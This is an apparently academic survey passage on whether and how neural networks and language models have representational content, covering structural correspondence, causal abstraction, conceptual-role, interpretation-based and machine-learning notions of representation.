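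Williams cites a 2024 study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick as evidence of sensitivity in language models. They found that when a model answers a question about the capital of Poland, certain layers add a vector that shifts the model's state from favouring "Poland" to favouring "Warsaw". When they added this vector to the model's states for other countries, it tended to move "China" toward "Beijing" and "Somalia" toward "Mogadishu". It often raised the right city's rank without making it the top answer, and in 37 percent of cases it had no effect. So the model seems to use a fairly general but unreliable step from countries to capitals.

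### Tasks for a model that has only text

It is harder to show that success depends on a match with the world. A text-only model takes in and produces only text, so its task may just be to produce probable continuations. In that case, matching the real capitals would matter only as far as it helped the model match what people write. This is the octopus problem applied to tasks instead of causes.

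Williams argues that human feedback can give fine-tuned models tasks that concern the world. A model with only pre-training has the task of predicting text, but Williams points out that it could still exploit a match with the world to do so. For example, to continue a text by someone who is bad at geography, it might start from the real capitals and then make its answer less accurate.

Williams also proposes an experiment to find out which correspondence a model exploits. It uses cases where the real relation differs from the statistical relation in text. Australia's capital is Canberra, but text may mention Australia more often with Sydney, and Nigeria more often with Lagos than with its capital, Abuja. Researchers would adjust the vectors in a layer to match the real relation between countries and capitals more closely, and separately to match the statistical relation more closely. The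 adjustment that improves performance more would show which correspondence the model relies on. Performance would mean giving true answers for a fine-tuned model and predicting text well for a pre-trained one.

The study by Chen and colleagues comes closest to this. They used probes to push the states of two models toward or away from a city's true coordinates. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while pushing them toward the coordinates helped only slightly, perhaps because the models were already close to their best. Williams thinks the study should have scored the models on how probable their answers were rather than on how true, because neither had been fine-tuned on human feedback. Williams also notes that the study did not test any rival correspondence, such as one with how often names occur together.

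The result could depend on which rival is chosen. How often names occur together is easy to rule out, because even text that mentions Sydney more often will usually name Canberra after "the capital of Australia is". The pattern of what writers say the capitals are would be much harder to rule out. It matches the facts wherever writers are right, so the experiment could separate the two only where many writers are wrong. In those cases, as with the Great Wall, a pre-trained model does better by matching the writers. Williams's experiment could therefore show that a pre-trained model relies on more than simple word associations, but it would be difficult to show that the model relies on the facts rather than on what people say about them. The experiment has a better chance of showing this with a fine-tuned model, provided that the model's raters knew more than the average writer.

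### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Huh and colleagues compared networks with different designs, including some trained on images and others on text, and reported that larger and better networks arrange the same inputs in increasingly similar ways. They explained this with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that all these networks are approaching a description of the single reality behind their data.

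The evidence consists of comparisons between kernels, tables of how similar a network's vectors are for each pair of inputs. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* calls one such measure, linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), the de facto standard in machine learning. If we leave out a step that centres the data, the score for networks f and g is

Σ K_f(i, j) K_g(i, j) / √(Σ K_f(i, j)² · Σ K_g(i, j)²),

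where K_f(i, j) is the similarity of f's vectors for inputs i and j, and each sum covers all pairs, including each input with itself.

Scores like this can rise just because networks get bigger. Suppose two networks have nothing in common and assign random vectors to 100 inputs. The score will be about 0.09 if each network has 10 units, 0.50 if each has 100, and 0.99 if each has 10,000. Random vectors in a very large space are nearly at right angles, so in both networks each input resembles only itself. To see how much of a score is due to size, we can shuffle the inputs of one network and calculate the score again. For the random networks with 10,000 units, it would still be 0.99.

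In 2026, Gröger and colleagues corrected the evidence to account for problems of this kind. Gilad Landau and Aviv Keren report in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that Gröger and colleagues proved that larger models have more opportunities for accidental matches. Many of the alignments that Huh and colleagues had reported disappeared after the correction, though some weaker ones remained. Gröger and colleagues called their own view Aristotelian because it holds only that networks may converge on local structures useful for their tasks.

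Landau and Keren think that even perfect alignment would not show what networks represent. If a state could be about either of two things that occur together, we cannot determine which by finding a similar state in another network. They suggest a more modest reading of the hypothesis, that networks converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data. They also recommend asking what the aligned states do in particular tasks, instead of comparing activations without reference to a task.

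This criticism is right about content, but alignment can still be evidence about information. If a network trained only on photographs and one trained only on text arrange animals in the same way, statistics found only in text cannot fully explain the match. The animals are a likely common cause, although people's choices about what to photograph and describe could also contribute. The alignments that survived the correction may therefore support the claim that text carries information about the world's structure, but they do not show that either network uses this information.

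### Whether exploitation brings back functions

The requirement of sensitivity is not enough without the one about success, as an example from Williams shows. By chance, the distances between states in a frog's brain could match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, and the frog's brain could be sensitive to those distances. The states still would not represent asteroids, because asteroids have nothing to do with how the frog feeds itself. To exclude asteroids, we need to know what counts as success for the frog.

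An account of success is an account of functions, in the broad sense of what a system is supposed to achieve. Williams's 2025 paper takes its account of functions from Shea, so its theory is very close to the standard one. It replaces correlation with correspondence as the relation between states and the world, but keeps the history that explains why the system behaves as it does.

A theory of content can do without selection more easily than it can do without functions. In 2026, Williams proposed deployment functions, which come from what people now use a model for, so a correspondence could contribute to success at a current task however the model was trained. Harding avoids the question of history by stipulating the task. Either approach could be combined with structural correspondence, but content would then be relative to a use or a choice of task.

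Another reason to keep functions is that they help explain how a representation can be wrong. Facchin points out that a correspondence can determine how a map represents a place without determining which place it represents. If a map represented whatever it matched best, a badly drawn map of Paris might turn out to be an accurate map of some other town, and no map could be wrong. We can call it a bad map of Paris because people made it and use it as a map of Paris. Similarly, the geometry of Llama-2's states may put a town far from its actual location, but this is an error only if training or use has given those states the function of locating that town.

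## Content from computational and inferential role

Structural theories compare relations among a network's states with relations among things in the world. Other theories start from a state's role inside the system, meaning what produces it and what it leads to. The word "and", for example, seems to get its meaning from how people reason with it, since it corresponds to no object.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give the most precise proposal of this kind for neural networks in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They suggest that a state gets its content from its role in an algorithm that the network implements. For example, if a variable in the algorithm stands for "these two shapes match" and a group of units realises that variable, the units inherit its content.

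### A circuit and a network that implements it

Their example is a task that psychologists have used to test children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A pair of identical diamonds is like a pair of identical smiling faces, but not like a pair made up of a smiling face and a frowning one. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not shown that they can.

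An obvious algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair match, then compares the two results. If the four objects are 0s and 1s, a simple circuit can do this. The variable B₁ is 1 if the first two inputs match and 0 otherwise, and B₂ is defined the same way for the other two. The output C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

The network has four inputs, two layers of four hidden units, and one output. The first hidden layer computes

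H₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), H₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁),

H₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), H₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃).

Let a be H₁ + H₂, which is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it does not, and let b be H₃ + H₄. The second layer computes max(0, a − b), max(0, b − a), a and b, and the output unit adds these with weights of 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99:

Y = max(0, |a − b| − 0.99a − 0.99b).

A Y of 0 counts as C = 1, and a positive Y counts as C = 0.

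For the input (1, 1, 1, 0), the first pair matches and the second does not, so a is 0 and b is 1. Y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so C is 0. The circuit gives the same answer, because B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 0.

Suppose a researcher keeps this input but sets H₁ and H₂ to 1 and 0, the values they would have if the first pair were 1 and 0. Then a and b are both 1, the sum inside the brackets is −1.98, and Y is 0, so C is 1. The corresponding intervention on the circuit sets B₁ to 0. Since B₂ is already 0, the circuit's output also changes to 1.

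| First pair | Second pair | Y | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 0 | 1 |
| Matches | Differs | 0.01 | 0 |
| Differs | Matches | 0.01 | 0 |
| Differs | Differs | 0 | 1 |

Causal abstraction is the general name for this kind of agreement. Let L be the network, H the algorithm and i an intervention on the network. Let τ translate the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and let ω translate interventions. Then H is an abstraction of L if

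τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention that ω covers, where Run gives the values of all the variables once the computation has finished. In other words, intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same values as translating the intervention and carrying it out on the algorithm. In the example, τ sets B₁ to 1 if H₁ and H₂ are equal and to 0 otherwise.

The agreement covers only hidden values that some input of 0s and 1s can produce. If a researcher set H₁ to 0.001 and H₂ to 0 while the second pair differed, Y would be about 0.008 and C would be 0, but the circuit would give 1. For this reason, researchers often use interchange interventions, in which they run the network on a second input and copy some of the resulting hidden values into the run on the first. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) contains a fuller version of the example and measures partial agreement as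 the share of these interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

### What the hidden units inherit

Suppose x₃ and x₄ represent the expressions on two faces. B₂ stands for "these faces have the same expression", and on the proposal, H₃ and H₄ together represent this too. Neither does so alone, since H₃ is 0 both when the faces match and when x₄ is larger. Geiger and colleagues argue that the pair meets Harding's criteria of information, use and possible misrepresentation. The pair correlates with whether the faces match, the output depends on it, and it can take the wrong value.

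Trained networks rarely have such a simple structure. In a network trained on the same task, no grouping of units matched the circuit until researchers rotated the coordinates of a hidden layer. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow a reversible recoding of the network's variables before the grouping. On their account, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is an abstraction of some permitted recoding of the network. The vehicles of content can then be directions or subspaces, but which ones count depends on which recodings the theory permits.

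### When every network implements every algorithm

In a second system, the variable D₁ records whether the first pair matches, and D₂ holds the final answer, computed from all four inputs in a single step. The output copies D₂, and nothing uses D₁. No variable records whether the second pair matches, but we can define one that is 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 otherwise, which always has the same value as B₂ in the circuit. With this recoding, the system implements the circuit, although it never compares the results for the two pairs.

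Intervening on B₁ in the recoded system is also odd, because it means fixing D₁ and replacing the rule for D₂ with one that depends only on the second pair. Geiger and colleagues accept that the vehicle in such a case cannot be a set of activation patterns, and suggest identifying it by the operations that put the system into the relevant state.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the problem is general. If any reversible recoding is allowed, every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task. The proof assumes that the network is large enough to accommodate the algorithm and that there are only countably many inputs, as with texts. It also assumes that different inputs always produce different states in every layer, so a hidden state identifies the input and a complicated enough recoding can work out what the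 algorithm would do with it. Finally, it assumes that every output can be reached from every layer, so some hidden state always makes the network produce the answer the algorithm requires.

Sutter and colleagues also experimented on networks that cannot do the task they are tested on. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order in which the names appear. They tested it on the Pythia models, a family of small language models. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. With a complex nonlinear recoding, interventions on this model agreed with the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, even before training, because the recoding had in effect learned the task itself. With linear recodings,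 agreement became nearly perfect only in the fully trained model.

Researchers who allow only linear recodings assume in advance how a network stores information and may miss what it stores in other ways, but if they allow any recoding, they can find whatever algorithm they look for. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled compromise and compare this dilemma to the older problem of how powerful a probe should be.

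If content comes from implemented algorithms, a network that implements more algorithms also has more contents. An untrained Pythia model would have a state that represents the order of the names, and the second system above would have one that represents whether the second pair matches. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) raised a similar objection to simple theories of computation, and David Chalmers replied that an implementation must also mirror the algorithm's causal structure. The new result strengthens the objection because the recoded networks do mirror that structure.

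### The appeal to generalisation

Geiger and colleagues leave the definition unrestricted and accept that a network implements an algorithm under any recoding, because researchers can use each recoding to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every true claim of this kind explains much. A good explanation should also help predict what a system will do with new inputs and after further training.

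They give the example of a child who succeeds with shapes and faces. If she uses the circuit's algorithm and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, she should also succeed with arrows. If she fails, her internal state represented sameness only within a narrower range of objects. Similarly, a recoding that reflects how a network actually works should still apply when the inputs change. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear recodings helped predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task. For example, a task about whether a price lies between two numbers could be altered by changing the currency.

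The dilemma paper has some evidence for this view. When Sutter and colleagues tested their recodings on sentences with names absent from the recodings' training data, agreement with the algorithm was low. But the recodings carried over to new sentences with familiar names, even in untrained models. A test of generalisation therefore needs inputs that differ from the training inputs in the right way, and it is hard to say in general which differences matter.

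Geiger and colleagues also point out that the required recodings can be very hard to learn. For one algorithm in the experiments, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step, agreement stayed near 50 percent with every kind of recoding. For other algorithms, however, recodings of untrained networks were easy enough to find, so difficulty of learning does not reliably exclude the bad cases.

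Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a stricter standard. An explanation of a network is faithful only if its intermediate steps, as well as its outputs, closely match the network's. But a recoding can make intermediate steps match too. Their requirement that good explanations compress what they explain is more useful here, because a recoding that needs many layers of its own to make an algorithm fit achieves very little compression.

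These are sensible standards for explanations, but they make content a matter of degree. A recoding can predict a network's behaviour well in some conditions and badly in others, and there may be no point at which a state starts to represent that two faces match. Geiger and colleagues seem willing to accept this, since they hold that claims about representation depend on what we want to explain.

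### When a network gets it wrong

To see how the proposal deals with misrepresentation, suppose a fault in the first network holds H₁ at 0. The pair (1, 0) then produces the same hidden values as a matching pair. Given the input (1, 0, 1, 1), a and b are 0 and the network outputs C = 1, which is wrong because only the second pair matches. It is natural to say that H₁ and H₂ misrepresent the first pair as matching, and that this misrepresentation explains the wrong answer. The fault causes errors on four of the 16 possible inputs.

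But a different circuit, in which the first variable is 1 whenever the first input is at least as large as the second, fits the faulty network perfectly. If the network implements that algorithm, H₁ and H₂ correctly represent that 1 is at least as large as 0, and nothing has gone wrong inside the network. This is the disjunction problem again, since "at least as large" here means "matching, or 1 followed by 0".

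Geiger and colleagues discuss a similar case and conclude that misrepresentation seems to require preferring some algorithms to others that fit better. They offer two possible reasons. One is simplicity, but this does not help with the faulty network, because "at least as large" is no more complicated than "equal". The other, which draws on work by Cameron Buckner, is that a larger system may treat the wrong answers as errors and tend to correct them, which makes the original circuit an ideal that the network moves toward. This would work if further training on the task repaired H₁, but then feedback determines what the hidden units are supposed to do, much as it does in Shea's version of the standard account.

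### Conceptual roles in language models

Geiger and colleagues leave open whether role is all there is to content. According to conceptual-role theories, which Ned Block defended in the 1980s, a concept's meaning comes from its relations to other concepts, especially in reasoning. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) apply this idea to language models in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. They object that the octopus argument assumes, without showing, that meaning depends on reference.

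They point out that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although there is nothing to point to. Even "postage stamp" gets its meaning from the concept's connections to payment, letters and delivery, not from the stamps people have seen. A country could have glass stamps, or stamps that exist only online, and we would recognise them as stamps because people pay for them to have letters delivered. When credit cards became a form of payment, people immediately understood that they could use them to buy stamps.

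Piantadosi and Hill argue that a model can learn the connections between concepts from text because the people who wrote the text used concepts connected in those ways. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. On their view, we can tell what a model means only by examining how its internal states relate to each other, not from its architecture, training data or training objective. On selection-based theories, by contrast, a model's training history is essential to what it means.

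Two later papers take up the idea. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) favours theories in which words refer to the world as speakers conceive of it, because they loosen the direct link between meaning and the external world. *Concept Alignment* (2024) starts from W. V. Quine's example of a linguist who hears someone say "gavagai" while pointing toward a rabbit, and cannot tell from this what the word means. It concludes that using the same words does not show that people and AI systems mean the same things, and that they need a shared conceptual structure.

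Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe several problems with the approach. If a concept's meaning depends on all its connections, changing any of them threatens to change every meaning in the system. A single training step might do this to a network. A defender could reply that similar roles give similar meanings, but would then need a way to measure how similar two roles are. It is also unclear whether learning which words tend to follow which amounts to having the right inferential roles. Text contains bad inferences and popular falsehoods, so something other than prediction has to make good inferences correct and bad ones mistaken.

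### One network of relations, many worlds

Millière and Buckner also list the problem of getting from roles to truth conditions, that is, to what the world would have to be like for a state to be true. The earlier objection that many coherent systems are possible is most serious here.

Even in logic, where conceptual-role theories are strongest, the relations among symbols can fail to determine what the symbols mean. Piantadosi and Hill say that a symbol means AND only if it interacts in the right way with the symbols for TRUE and FALSE. Some electronic components output a high voltage exactly when both input voltages are high. If high means TRUE and low means FALSE, such a component computes AND. If high means FALSE and low means TRUE, it computes OR, because its output is FALSE only when both inputs are FALSE. The voltages and the relations among them are the same in both cases.

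Inference can distinguish "and" from "or", because people infer p from "p and q" but not from "p or q". But this works only if something determines which states count as accepting a claim. A system's behaviour could determine this, for example if the system acts on the claims it accepts.

Physical concepts raise the same problem. Piantadosi and Hill use the law that force equals mass times acceleration to show how concepts can get meaning from their relations to each other. But voltage equals current times resistance, so the form of the law does not distinguish force from voltage. Adding more physics would rule out interpreting force as voltage, since the two behave differently elsewhere, but each addition brings in more terms that need interpreting. Some alternative interpretations may also fit everything a model has learned, as with the fruit on the second pair of islands, which produces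 the same messages as coconuts do.

Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that some further factor must connect at least part of the network of representations to the world more directly. A defender of conceptual roles could reply that the two octopuses have the same concept and merely live near different fruit. That may be the right way to explain their reasoning, since they would draw the same conclusions from the same messages, but it leaves open which fruit a state has to fit to be correct.

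Piantadosi and Hill leave room for a connection of this kind because, unlike some more radical philosophers, they count reference as an optional aspect of a concept's role, which matters for some concepts and not for others. This makes their view more plausible, but it also allows the role of "coconut" to include relations to coconuts, which the word's relations to other words cannot explain.

### Where the inputs get their content

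The circuit example has the same gap. Geiger and colleagues openly assume that the inputs and outputs already have content, and ask only how the states in between acquire theirs. Suppose two copies of the network run the same algorithm with the same weights, but one is connected to a camera that registers smiles and frowns, and the other to a camera that registers up and down arrows. If H₃ and H₄ represent matching expressions in one copy and matching directions in the other, the difference must come from outside the algorithm.

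When the inputs come from cameras, the obvious source of their content is a causal-informational relation. Faces cause the values of x₃ and x₄, which carry information about expressions, and H₃ and H₄ therefore carry information about whether the expressions match. An experimenter could instead decide that 1 stands for a smile. The inputs would then have content without any faces, but only content derived from the experimenter's mind.

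The network's outputs could also help determine what it represents. If the network controls a machine that sorts photographs of faces, the sorting's success depends on the faces. But this is also a relation to the world outside the network, and it needs an account of what counts as success.

Some role-based theories included such relations from the beginning. According to Millière and Buckner, Block's original version required roles that mediate between sensory inputs and behavioural outputs, neither of which language models have in any straightforward sense. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* explains that Robert Brandom's theory of meaning counts the situations related to a claim and its consequences as well as its inferential relations to other claims. The paper suggests that models trained on images as well as text may fit this theory better.

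So supplying the missing content brings back causal-informational relations, unless someone simply decides what the content is. Role still explains much that those relations cannot explain alone. The hidden pair correlates with many things, including the exact brightness of the photographs, and the algorithm helps explain why it represents a match rather than one of the others. The algorithm also shows how the contents of several states combine to produce an answer.

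In a language model, this division of labour favours content about text. The inputs in the mango task are names in a certain order, and a state that realises the algorithm's one variable can represent that order whether or not Juana exists. A state can represent that Juana received the mango only if the name "Juana" stands for a person, and nothing in the algorithm makes it stand for one.

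## Content from interpretation, and notions of representation specific to machine learning

On interpretation-based accounts, a system has whatever beliefs and goals it has under the best overall interpretation. Someone who looked at everything the model does, including how it continues stories and answers questions about who owns what, might make the best sense of it by treating "Juana" as a person's name. On these accounts, that would be enough for "Juana" to stand for a person, even though neither the algorithm nor any single state in the mango task makes it do so.

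### Solving for beliefs

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers traces this approach to the 1970s, when Donald Davidson and David Lewis asked how an interpreter who knew nothing about a person's mind could work out what that person believes and means. Davidson's interpreter starts from what the person says and does, while Lewis's starts from all the physical facts about the person, including facts about the brain. Chalmers adds a version for computers, in which the interpreter starts from a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its surroundings. The aim is to work out the network's propositional attitudes, such as believing that Oslo is north of Madrid.

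A probe alone does not show what a model believes. Even if Llama-2 has a direction for latitude, the direction itself is not a claim about anything, though Oslo's position along it might amount to the claim that Oslo is at a certain latitude. The interpreter also has to determine whether the model believes that claim or has some other attitude towards it. A model continuing a novel in which Oslo lies on the equator may need to represent Oslo as being there without believing that it is.

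Suppose a robot goes to the kitchen. It may want coffee and believe the coffee is there, or it may want tea and believe the tea is there. If it then sees someone carry the coffee to the study and follows, the first interpretation still works, while the second needs an extra assumption, such as a belief that the tea has moved too. Now suppose someone secretly moves the coffee and the robot goes to where it used to be. A false belief about where the coffee is explains more of the robot's behavior than the loss of its desire for coffee would. Interpretation therefore allows a system to have false beliefs, although it assumes that most of its beliefs are true or at least reasonable.

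Interpretation from behaviour alone does not identify a vehicle. It would assign the same beliefs to a second robot that behaved like the first but looked up each action in an enormous table. Chalmers's version can identify a vehicle, because the interpreter also has the weights and activations. But an interpreter who has those and the history could apply the standard account. Interpretation would then be a way of discovering contents that information and selection had already fixed. It is a rival theory only if a state has its content because it is part of the best interpretation.

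It may also be unclear which system to interpret. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that many AI systems now combine language models with external memory, tools and the ability to run code. The content might belong to the model, to a planning component, or to the whole system over time. They suggest that different components may acquire content in different ways, which would be hard to reconcile with a theory that starts from the whole.

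### Does an agent need coherent representations?

Shea, in *Representation and Agency* (2026), contrasts this approach with realism about representation. For instrumentalists, many of them inspired by Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", to represent goals and ways to achieve them is to display a certain pattern of behaviour. The pattern must be fairly coherent, or there would be nothing to interpret. Realists hold that representations are real internal states, and their theories can assign content to each state separately, whether or not the states cohere.

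Suppose a model answers either yes or no when asked whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, depending on how the question is phrased. An instrumentalist may conclude that the model has no definite belief on this. A realist can say that it has two states with opposite contents, one of them false.

Shea argues that realists should require some coherence of agents, though not of representations in general. An agent with several goals has to trade them off in a fairly stable way. An AI assistant might pay $3 to finish one job a minute sooner, then accept a minute's delay on the next job to save $1. Its user would then have waited just as long overall and be $2 poorer. The assistant could calculate each step correctly and still undermine its own goals. Shea thinks this danger grows as systems get better at pursuing goals, so engineers who want to build agents will have to design or train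 them to be consistent.

Sprevak and Fallon draw the stronger conclusion that realists should perhaps ascribe representations to agents all at once rather than one by one, but Shea's argument does not require this. If we already know that a system is an agent, its coherence is a reason to doubt an interpretation that gives it wildly conflicting goals. But Shea accepts that human agents are often substantially incoherent, so this is not a strong reason, and it does not help us decide whether a state in Llama-2 represents a latitude or a country. It also does not apply to networks that are not agents, which can still have representations on a realist theory.

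### Egan: content as a gloss

Frances Egan agrees with realists that there are internal vehicles, but denies that their content contributes to scientific explanation. *Content is pragmatic* argues that even Shea's theory needs pragmatic considerations to yield determinate contents. Egan does not think this matters much, because in her view cognitive science can explain what it needs to without content.

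Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, sets out Egan's argument and replies to it. According to Egan, the "theory proper" of a cognitive capacity has three parts: the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, the algorithms and structures that compute it, and facts about what the internal states normally correlate with in the environment. She argues that these are enough to explain why the system succeeds and why it sometimes fails, and that content belongs to a "gloss" that connects the theory to the researchers' original question. For example, a group of neurons that responds to faces also responds to face-like shapes, and to two dots above a curved line. Researchers call it a representation of faces because they want to know how people recognise faces.

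Egan thinks content would be part of the theory proper only if scientists identified internal states partly by their content and some natural relation determined that content. She thinks neither condition holds, and edge detection shows why the first is doubtful. In a simplified detector, each unit adds the brightness on its left to the brightness on its right and subtracts twice its own. For brightness values of 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, the four middle units give 0, 4, −4, 0, and the jump from positive to negative marks the edge. If the inputs came from a microphone at successive moments, the same computation would mark the start of a sound, and the internal states would have different content.

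Heemskerk accepts both conditions and argues that some research meets them. The main example is a 2017 study of face recognition by Chang and Tsao, who recorded from cells in monkeys' brains. Each cell's response depended on a face's position along one dimension of a space of possible faces, and hardly changed when a face varied in other ways. Heemskerk argues that scientists identify these states by what they represent, and that this content is determined by the brain's abilities to distinguish faces and decode the responses, not by the researchers' interests.

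Egan requires that a change in content make a difference to the system itself, so applying her requirement depends on what counts as a difference. Heemskerk proposes that a change in content meets the requirement if it affects how well the system performs the capacity that scientists are studying, or forces the system to perform that capacity in another way. By this standard, moving the edge detector from a camera to a microphone does make a difference, because the detector can no longer find edges. Egan could reply that "finding edges" describes what we wanted to explain, and that the explanation itself still consists of arithmetic and correlations.

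Networks seem to support Egan's view, since researchers can calculate every output of Othello-GPT without mentioning a board. But research on the same network shows that some descriptions of content are wrong, not merely inconvenient. Suppose a researcher decides that a direction represents "black disc here", when it really corresponds to "my disc here". Adding the direction on black's turn makes the network treat the square as black, as the researcher expects. On white's turn, it makes the network treat the square as white, whichever description the researcher prefers.

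Egan could count the correlation with "mine" among the environmental facts in the theory proper, but would then concede that the network's processing favours one correlation over another, which is most of what a realist wants. However, no such experiment can distinguish "my disc here" from the history of moves that always accompanies it. Network research therefore supports Heemskerk where the network responds differently to the rival contents, but it does not refute Egan's view where the responses are the same.

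Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito (2020), in *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?*, also argue that a view like Egan's leads back toward realism. They conclude that purely mathematical contents justify talk of what a state is about. But their argument depends on the free-energy principle, an ambitious theory that living things persist by minimising a measure of surprise, and someone who doubts the principle has little reason to accept the conclusion.

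### Any function of the input

Machine-learning researchers usually mean something simpler by "representation". *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) describes representations as transformed versions of the input that capture information relevant to later tasks. It cites Bengio, Courville and Vincent, who define representation learning as finding transformations that make useful information easier to extract.

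For example, suppose a classifier has to decide whether a point (x₁, x₂) lies inside the circle of radius 1 around the origin. No straight line separates the points inside this circle from those outside it, so a linear classifier fails. If an earlier layer computes r = x₁² + x₂², the classifier only has to check whether r is less than 1. The new representation contains less information, since it drops the point's direction from the origin, but it is much better for this task.

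However, r cannot be false. For the point (0.6, 0.6), r is 0.72, and a layer that computes r can give no other value. If the task also required the direction, r would be a poor representation but not a false one. If usefulness is not required either, every intermediate result in a network is a representation, including the output of a unit that later layers ignore.

This concept suits engineers, who want to compare ways of encoding data. It causes problems when they use it to draw conclusions about what networks represent in the philosophical sense. *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that this shift from engineering to talk of mental representation has already happened in claims that different models are converging on one picture of reality.

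### Recovering the input

Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, offer a more precise definition and try to make room for error. They reject the crude causal view that a state represents whatever input caused it. On their definition, an activation vector h represents a signal s if a readout procedure π recovers s from it:

h represents s if and only if π(h) = s.

The signal can be the whole input or some fact about it, such as what kind of object is in a picture. Many different vectors can represent the same signal, and representation size measures how widely those vectors are spread.

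In their experiments, a vector was read out by searching for an input that would produce it, or come as close as possible. Suppose a layer has two units that both copy a number x, so the input 3 produces (3, 3). If someone changes the vector to (1, 5), no input produces it exactly. The input that comes closest, measured by squared error, is the average of the two entries, which is still 3. The vector (0, 6) also gives 3. With 100 copies and an independent random error of about 1 in each, the average would typically be off by only 0.1. This kind of redundancy makes the representation size large.

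Onoo and colleagues found a similar effect in real networks. In the lower and middle layers of VGG19, an image classifier, they added so much noise to a vector that its correlation with the original was only 0.3. The picture they recovered from it still correlated at 0.9 or more with the original picture. They found similar patterns in parts of two other vision models and also recovered texts from altered vectors in language models.

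These results show that the layers preserve a great deal of detail in a form that survives damage, but not that the network uses this detail. In the two-unit example, a later layer might read only the first unit and so treat (1, 5) as 1, although the search recovers 3. The network might also never produce the altered vectors by itself.

On this account, h misrepresents if π(h) differs from the correct signal for the input, as given by a second function called the reference mapping. But when the readout is a search for the whole input, this kind of error can hardly occur in an undisturbed network. The true input always matches its own vector perfectly, so the search can go wrong only if it stops too early or if another input produces the same vector. For instance, if a layer computes x₁ + x₂, then (1, 2) and (2, 1) both give 3, and the search may return the wrong pair. That happens because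 the layer has lost information about the order of the numbers, not because it represents their order falsely.

Error is easier to find when the readout is a person's report. If the person sees a rope and reports a snake, then on this account the state in the visual system misrepresents the rope. But the word "snake" already has a meaning, and the researcher has decided that the correct answer is the kind of object in view. The account relies on these contents without explaining them. It also locates the error in the visual state, although the error may have occurred later, when the person chose the word.

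Onoo and colleagues add a condition to exclude readouts that return the same answer for every input. The readout must be right about at least two inputs with different correct answers. This condition is very weak, because a readout that was right about only two pictures out of 1,000 could meet it. The network would then count as misrepresenting the other 998, when it would be more natural to say that the readout misreads the network.

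Dreams are a harder case than the paper suggests. If a sleeper dreams of a dog, the correct signal is "no stimulus" and the readout is "dog". Onoo and colleagues do not regard this as misrepresentation in the strict sense, but it seems to qualify under their own formula because the two signals differ. To exempt the dream, they would need to explain why a state's function changes during sleep, or at least why the usual standard of correctness no longer applies.

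| Account | What fixes content | Information | Use | Misrepresentation | Determinate content | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best interpretation | What makes most sense of the whole system | Usually, since most beliefs should be true | Yes, in behaviour | Yes | Only if one interpretation is best | Not from behaviour alone |
| Egan's gloss | Researchers' interests | Yes | Yes | Only relative to the gloss | By choice | Yes |
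| Any function of the input | The input and the function | Usually | Not required | No | No | Yes |
| Recoverability | A chosen readout | Yes | Not required | Only relative to a chosen standard | By choice | Yes, often many vectors |

### A separate concept for AI?

In *Mental, scientific, and artificial representations* (2026), Nina Poth and Annika Schuster argue that AI has its own concept of representation. According to Sprevak and Fallon's summary, this concept differs from those of cognitive science and scientific modelling in three respects: semantic content, the ability to misrepresent, and use.

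We can see the three respects by comparing the frog with a model of an epidemic, the kind of representation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* discusses. First, scientists decide which epidemic their model is about, whereas on the standard account the frog's history determines what its visual state is about. An engineer's vector need not be about anything beyond the input. Second, epidemiologists may simplify their model by knowingly assuming something false, such as that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. A false state in the frog is a failure, while a vector in the engineering sense is only more or less useful. Third, scientists use the model to reason about an epidemic, and the frog uses its state to catch food. Later layers may use a vector, but so may an engineer who copies it into a different program.

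Whether a whole network can serve as a scientific model is a separate dispute. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) argues that deep learning models are highly idealised models that represent their targets. Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, argues that standard networks built with few theoretical constraints fall short as scientific models because they lack the interpretation that normally connects a model to its target. Either view could be right regardless of what a network's internal states represent. For example, a network could be useless as a model of the weather but still contain a state that represents rain.

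Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, takes the opposite view from Poth and Schuster on internal states, arguing that artificial networks, like brains, have representations in the philosophical sense. Part of the argument is that a system cannot learn a separate response to every possible input. Even a picture made of 100 black or white pixels can take about 10³⁰ forms, so a successful system has to rely on the structure of the world. This is a good reason to expect networks to have informative internal states, but it is less clear that it shows those states have conditions under which they would be false.

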